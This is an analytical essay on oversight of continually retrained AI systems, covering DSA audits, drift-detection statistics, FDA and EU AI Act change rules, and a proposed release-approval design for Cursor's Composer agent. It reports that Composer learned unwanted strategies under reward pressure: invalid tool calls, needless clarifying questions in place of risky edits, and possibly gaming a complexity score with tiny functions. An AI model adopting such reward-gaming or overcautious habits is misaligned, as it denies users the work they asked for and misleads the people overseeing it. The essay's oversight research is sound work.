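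Auditors have done little to settle when platforms should carry out an early assessment. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that auditors recommended clearer internal policies on this in at least three of the first 19 audits. They did not propose a threshold themselves, so platforms largely set the standard for their own conduct.

Auditors also avoided judging the algorithms. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, points out that EY, which audited YouTube, declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about TikTok and LinkedIn. EY did inspect the code and documentation of YouTube's recommender, and confirmed that its main parameters matched the public description. But a retrained model can use the same inputs very differently,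 so it would pass this check even if its strategy had changed greatly.

The audits have also been weakest where regulators were most concerned. Auditors gave no conclusion on four platforms' main risk duties because the European Commission was already investigating them. But X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommender affected risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations and hired another auditor, which gave no conclusion on matters under investigation.

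In the second round, negative audit opinions fell from 11% to 6%, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. This could reflect better compliance or more lenient auditing. Google's results suggest that the checks are still procedural. Its *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) says EY found its services compliant with 331 of 352 obligations. EY recommended that Google's template for early assessments state whether a new function had changed the overall risk and address factors such as recommender design, and Google agreed to update it. None of EY's recommendations on these risk duties mentions retraining.

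### Enforcement in 2026

Regulators have started to act on the duty to assess risks before a launch, but the changes they investigated were easy to see. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had assessed the risks of functions from Grok, an AI model, before deploying them, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It also extended an older investigation to cover X's switch to a recommender based on Grok, as SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* explains. X had announced that switch, but there would be no announcement to prompt an investigation if an existing recommender learned an equally large change through retraining.

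Other cases concern features that do not change between versions. In July 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram over autoplay and infinite scroll (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU*). It had made similar findings against TikTok in February, although it also told TikTok to adapt its recommender.

The case closest to learned strategy came in November, when the European Commission published *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. It concerns "rabbit holes", in which a user shows interest in a subject such as sadness or body image and the feed responds with more and more of it. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed this risk or done enough to reduce it. TikTok can still contest the findings.

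TikTok's risk report shows why an outsider would struggle to notice a change in the feed's behavior. The company uses *dispersion models* to avoid recommending long runs of similar videos that are allowed but may be harmful in quantity. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the report doesn't state how much repetition TikTok allows, only that TikTok adjusts the amount as new information arrives. As evidence that the remaining risk is moderate, TikTok cites figures on removals of videos that break its rules, but these don't measure repetition of the allowed videos that the dispersion models deal with.

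Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* reviewed how the November 2025 risk reports covered threats to elections and public debate. It found that platforms still attribute these risks mainly to bad actors. A recommender that learns a harmful pattern from ordinary users doesn't fit that description, which may make the problem easier to miss.

Isola argues that the right measure is how often, and for how long, users receive a series of recommendations made harmful by repetition. This would also measure drift well, because it applies to every version of the feed, whether or not the platform considers the latest retraining important. Some researchers have proposed that auditors test recommenders with simulated users. An auditor could run the same simulated users every week, each watching a few sad videos, and record how many more the feed offers. This could reveal a change between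 yearly audits without a report from the platform. It would not show how real people change in response to the feed, so the platform would still need long holdouts.

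## Designing an approval step for a model that updates several times a day

A model that updates every five hours, as Composer can, goes through about 1,750 versions a year. Nobody can study each one, so software has to approve most of them. The operator still has to decide what the software checks and which versions it holds for a person to review.

### Correcting for 1,750 tests a year

Suppose the software tests one measure on every version, such as how often the agent edits a file, with a 5% false alarm rate. With 1,750 versions a year, it would raise about 88 false alarms (1,750 × 0.05) even if the agent's behavior never changed. With 20 such measures, it would raise 1,750 a year, or an average of one per version.

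The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. For at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in a year on one measure, each test must have a false alarm rate of 0.05 / 1,750, or about 0.003%. A result then has to be 4.19 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. With the usual 0.84 added for 80% power, the minimum detectable drift rises from 2.8 to 5.03 standard errors. Detecting a drift of the same number of points as before therefore takes (5.03 / 2.8)² ≈ 3.2 times as many questions. For 20 measures the multiple is 4.1, so extra measures increase it fairly little.

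Most operators could accept more false alarms than that. An operator willing to investigate one a month across all 20 measures can allow 12 false alarms in the year's 35,000 tests, so each test can have a false alarm rate of 0.034%. Each test then needs 2.5 times as many questions as the uncorrected test. This calculation works even if the measures are correlated, because the expected numbers of false alarms still add up.

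Testing in two stages takes less work. The software still runs the 5% test first, and if that raises an alarm, it repeats the test with new questions at a 1% false alarm rate. This cuts the false alarms on one measure from 88 a year to about one, and only one unchanged version in 20 needs the second test. It also reduces power, since a real change has to set off both tests. If the first has 80% power and the second 95%, together they have about 76%.

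The second test also needs new answers from the baseline. If the software compares every version with the same stored answers and those answers happen to be unusual, many versions in a row will trigger false alarms. Collecting many more answers from the baseline than from each new version reduces this problem, and the operator has to do it only once.

The number of tests may also grow. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. Ten such versions, each updated every five hours, would mean about 17,500 releases a year.

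### Small changes that add up

Suppose each update moves a trait by 0.1 percentage points in the same direction. Fifty updates, which take just over ten days, move it by 5 points. The operator's test has a minimum detectable drift of 3.2 points, close to the best that Kaplan achieved.

If the operator compares each version with the one before, the test raises an alarm 5.1% of the time, versus 5.0% if nothing had changed. Detecting a 0.1-point step with 80% power would take (3.2 / 0.1)² ≈ 1,000 times as many questions, because precision grows only with the square root of their number. Kaplan used 360 answers per model, so the operator would need about 360,000 scored answers every five hours.

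*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual paper on managing deployed language models, recommends testing each update on a permanent set of requests and on a fresh set that reflects new conditions. It measures drift as the probability that two consecutive versions choose different outcomes for the same request, such as answering, declining or asking a person. This would reveal many silent changes, but the operator can't add up the results to find the total change and has to compare the first and last versions directly. If each of 50 updates changes the outcome for 1% of requests, the last version might differ from the first on anything from 0% of requests, if later updates reverse earlier ones, to 50%, if each update affects different requests.

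Comparing each update with a fixed baseline makes it possible to detect drift that builds up slowly. In the example, drift from the baseline reaches 3.2 points after 32 updates, or just under a week, which gives the test an 80% chance of detecting it. Reaching the same chance takes 58 updates, or 12 days, if the threshold is corrected for a year of tests on one measure. A fixed baseline also helps separate steady pressure from noise. If each update moved the trait by 0.1 points in a random direction, 50 updates would typically move it by only about 0.7 points.

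A *limit on total drift* lets releases continue only while there is good evidence that the total change is still small, whereas an ordinary alarm lets them continue until there is good evidence of a change. Suppose the limit is 5 points. The test's standard error is 3.2 / 2.8 ≈ 1.14 points, so the measured drift must be below 5 − 1.645 × 1.14 ≈ 3.1 to give 95% confidence that the true drift is below 5. In the example, releases would stop after about 31 updates. If nothing had drifted, they would still stop by mistake five or six times a year. The advantage is that an imprecise test blocks releases instead of letting drift through, which gives the operator a reason to pay for a better one.

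Neither method covers traits that nobody measures, so the operator also needs a periodic full review, with new questions and people reading transcripts. Even with weekly reviews, about 34 versions in between get no full review. A review can also hide drift if it resets the baseline. If the operator accepts a 4-point change at each quarterly review, the model could drift 16 points in a year.

A fixed baseline becomes less useful with age. Programming libraries and tools change, so some of the old version's answers become wrong. Approved improvements also shift the measurements, until eventually every new version sets off the alarm. The operator can then adopt a recently reviewed version as the new baseline, run both baselines on the same questions, and add the difference to a running total of change since the original. But each replacement adds measurement error. If the comparisons are equally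 precise and independent, a total built from four of them has twice the standard error of one. An operator who keeps the original version runnable, and not just its saved answers, can occasionally compare it directly with the current version.

### Predetermined change plans

Medical device regulators have tried to avoid approving every update separately by approving a range of changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides the plan into three parts: a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make; a modification protocol, which explains how it will develop, test and release them; and an assessment of their impact. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without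 a new application for each one.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff capture ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorized it with such a plan in February 2020.

The FDA's final guidance recommends limiting these plans to a small number of specific modifications (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*). A change outside the plan still needs a new application, as the law firm Ballard Spahr explains in *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. The impact assessment covers the combined effect of the changes as well as each one separately.

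A plan for a coding agent could allow retraining on the latest user reactions with the same reward. Its protocol could require the edit rate for each kind of request to stay within 3 points of the baseline. A new reward or a new tool would need separate approval.

### Continued learning under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices. The provider must carry out a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, and must repeat it after a *substantial modification*. Article 43 makes an exception for systems that keep learning. A change to such a system isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

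For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outside body has to agree that the range of permitted change is reasonable.

The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that learned changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, but that providers can choose how broadly to define that assessment. It also describes a hypothetical case where a change within one system's approved range causes problems in another. A hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses those scores to set its alarm thresholds after surgery. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but changes what a given score means,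 so the second system may perform worse even though it has not changed.

CERRE generally wants routine updates to stay outside the rules on substantial modification. This would suit companies such as Microsoft, one of several members that gave the project support or input. But CERRE also suggests that the EU's AI Office could require a periodic check of whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification. It doesn't say how to measure their combined effect.

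The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. It left the exception for continued learning unchanged. In general, the Act will cover systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly afterward, and it isn't clear that a strategy a system learned by itself would count as a design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes. An ordinary coding agent isn't on the high-risk list, so the Act doesn't require an assessment that could serve as a baseline.

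### Three categories for bank models

European banking rules use numbers to define a material change. Many banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are. The result is *risk-weighted exposure*, the amount lent adjusted for risk, and a lower figure lets the bank hold less capital. The European Banking Authority's *Final Report on RTS on assessing materiality of IRB model changes* (2026) sorts changes to these models into three categories. It is a draft that the European Commission has to endorse, but it keeps the categories in use since 2014.

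| What the bank must do | Fall in risk-weighted exposure |
|---|---|
| Get permission first | At least 1.5% of the whole group's total, or at least 15% for the loans that the model rates |
| Give two months' notice | At least 5% for the loans that the model rates |
| Report afterward, at least once a year | Any other change |

Some changes need permission or notice regardless of their numerical effect. For example, a bank needs permission to replace a simple linear model with a neural network.

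The bank has to measure the effect of a change by comparing results on the same set of loans before and after it. This separates a change in the model from a change in its circumstances, just as reweighting does for live traffic. Recalibrating a model counts as a change even if the only reason is new data, so the rules also cover routine retraining.

Banks also may not split one material change into several smaller ones. Suppose a bank makes 11 changes that each reduce risk-weighted exposure by 1.6%. Each is below the 5% threshold, but together they reduce exposure by 16% (1 − 0.984¹¹), which requires permission. The draft combines changes that are similar in nature or happen at the same time, but it doesn't clearly combine different kinds of change made months apart, which is how a continually retrained model might drift.

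A model could also start to rate different borrowers as risky while the total stays the same, much as a coding agent can change its strategy without changing its score. The draft therefore requires permission for any change that fundamentally alters how the model ranks borrowers or distributes them across grades, but each bank decides how large a change must be to need permission.

The European Banking Authority revised the rules partly because too many changes needed permission, which strained supervisors and delayed improvements to the models. The draft therefore moves many kinds of change into the lower categories unless they cross a numerical threshold. An AI company would probably have the same problem much sooner if it sent every doubtful version to a small review team.

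### Can an approved range include an unforeseen strategy?

A plan that approves a range of updates in advance can let through an unwanted strategy if the range is defined by the kind of update or the system's performance. Composer's unwanted strategies came from the same training process, with the same objective, as its improvements. A plan that allowed retraining on user feedback as long as the evaluation scores held up would have allowed both the improvements and the unwanted strategies.

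Approving a range for measured behavior is safer, but the range can still be too loose. In the earlier example, an agent edited files in 90% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones, for an overall rate of 81%. If it began to edit files in 96% of easy requests and 46% of hard ones, the overall rate would still be 81%. An approved range of 78 to 84% would allow this change, while a separate range for hard requests would exclude it.

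The wording of the AI Act leaves some doubt about whether its exception for continued learning covers a new strategy. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the exception, describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which is close to a description of a new strategy. But the provider must also have determined the change in advance and assessed it, so the exception shouldn't cover a strategy that nobody foresaw. Even then, the strategy is a substantial modification only if it also affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose.

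The FDA's preference for specific changes gives a clearer answer, since a strategy missing from the description is outside the plan. Approving changes in advance leaves people with fewer decisions to make, but under either set of rules, the provider still has to notice that the strategy has changed before anyone can enforce the limits.

### A possible design

No operator seems to have published a trial of a complete approval process for a model that updates several times a day. The design proposed below combines methods that others have used separately. The combination is untested, and its thresholds are illustrative.

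The first step is to keep a complete record of each version. Besides the date, settings and approver, it should include the parent version, the training data, the reward, the test results, and how many training examples the software discarded and why.

Next, software runs quick checks on every version. It runs a fixed set of test questions and counts events in the logs, such as edits, questions to the user and invalid tool calls, separately for each kind of request. It compares the results with those of the previous version, the last version that people fully reviewed, and the original baseline. Log counts make small changes much easier to detect because they don't need a scorer. For an edit rate near 81%, detecting a change of 0.1 percentage points would take about 2.4 million independent requests from each version. However, if each version is live for five hours, successive versions serve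 users at different times of day, so their traffic differs. Keeping a random group of users on an older version (a holdout) allows a comparison over the same hours.

The software then sorts versions into three categories, as banks do. A version within every limit goes ahead. A version that triggers an alarm waits while a person reads sessions in which it behaved differently from the older version. Reviewers carry out a full review every week, and whenever total drift reaches its limit or someone changes the reward, tools or training method. With one false alarm a month, there would be about 64 reviews a year, plus any for real changes. The reviewers must be able to refuse a release.

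If a reviewer holds back a new version, the next round of training should start from the version still in service, because that version is producing the new data. Starting from the held version would mean training it on data from an older one, which Jackson and colleagues warn would increase the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps.

Approved versions go to a small share of users in a first stage, before everyone gets them. Users of Cursor's Composer model usually react within an hour of a suggested edit, so an hour-long first stage could catch obvious failures. Cursor expects future agents to work for several hours before they return to the user. The first stage might then need to last longer than the five hours before the next version is ready.

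Finally, the operator keeps earlier versions ready to return to service, along with their prompts and tools. These should include versions older than the most recent one, which will be almost as bad as the current version if the model has gone wrong over 50 small updates. After a rollback, as after a restart from a clean context, the unwanted strategy will probably return unless the operator also changes the reward.

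An operator could also release less often. In the drift example, a week of updates moves the trait by about 3.4 points, just above the 3.2 points the test can detect. Volunteers could use the fast-changing versions and supply the training data, while everyone else received one reviewed version a week. The volunteers might not be typical users, but most customers would be better protected.

### Composer's two strategies

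Cursor hasn't published how quickly either strategy grew, so it's only possible to say which steps could have caught them.

| Step | Broken tool calls | Questions instead of risky edits |
|---|---|---|
| Update record | Yes, if it counted discarded examples | Only helps to date the change |
| Checks against the previous version | Yes, with enough logged calls | Only if the edit rate fell quickly |
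| Checks against a fixed baseline | Yes | Yes, especially for risky requests |
| Human review | Yes, from the logs | Yes, by judging whether the questions were needed |
| Staged release | Perhaps, if tasks visibly failed | Unlikely, because each question can seem reasonable |
| Retained version | Limits the harm | Limits the harm and allows a fair comparison |

The broken calls might have shown up first in the update record, because the number of examples discarded for invalid calls should have risen as the habit grew. The rise in invalid calls would also have been visible in the logs. If 1% of calls were invalid and each update added 0.1 percentage points, about 160,000 independent calls from each version would be enough to detect the change from a single update.

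The most useful check on the clarifying questions is to compare the edit rate on clear but risky requests with a fixed baseline. But a falling edit rate could also mean that Composer had become properly cautious. A reviewer could settle this by reading cases where the old version made a good edit and the new one asked a question whose answer was already in the request.

This design looks good partly because both strategies are already known, which makes it easy to choose the right counts. Jackson and colleagues mention that a model might also learn to split code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score. This might not change the counts of edits, questions and invalid calls at all. A reviewer might notice the odd code, or a language model comparing the two versions' work might point it out. If neither did, the software would keep approving versions with this habit about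 34 times a week.
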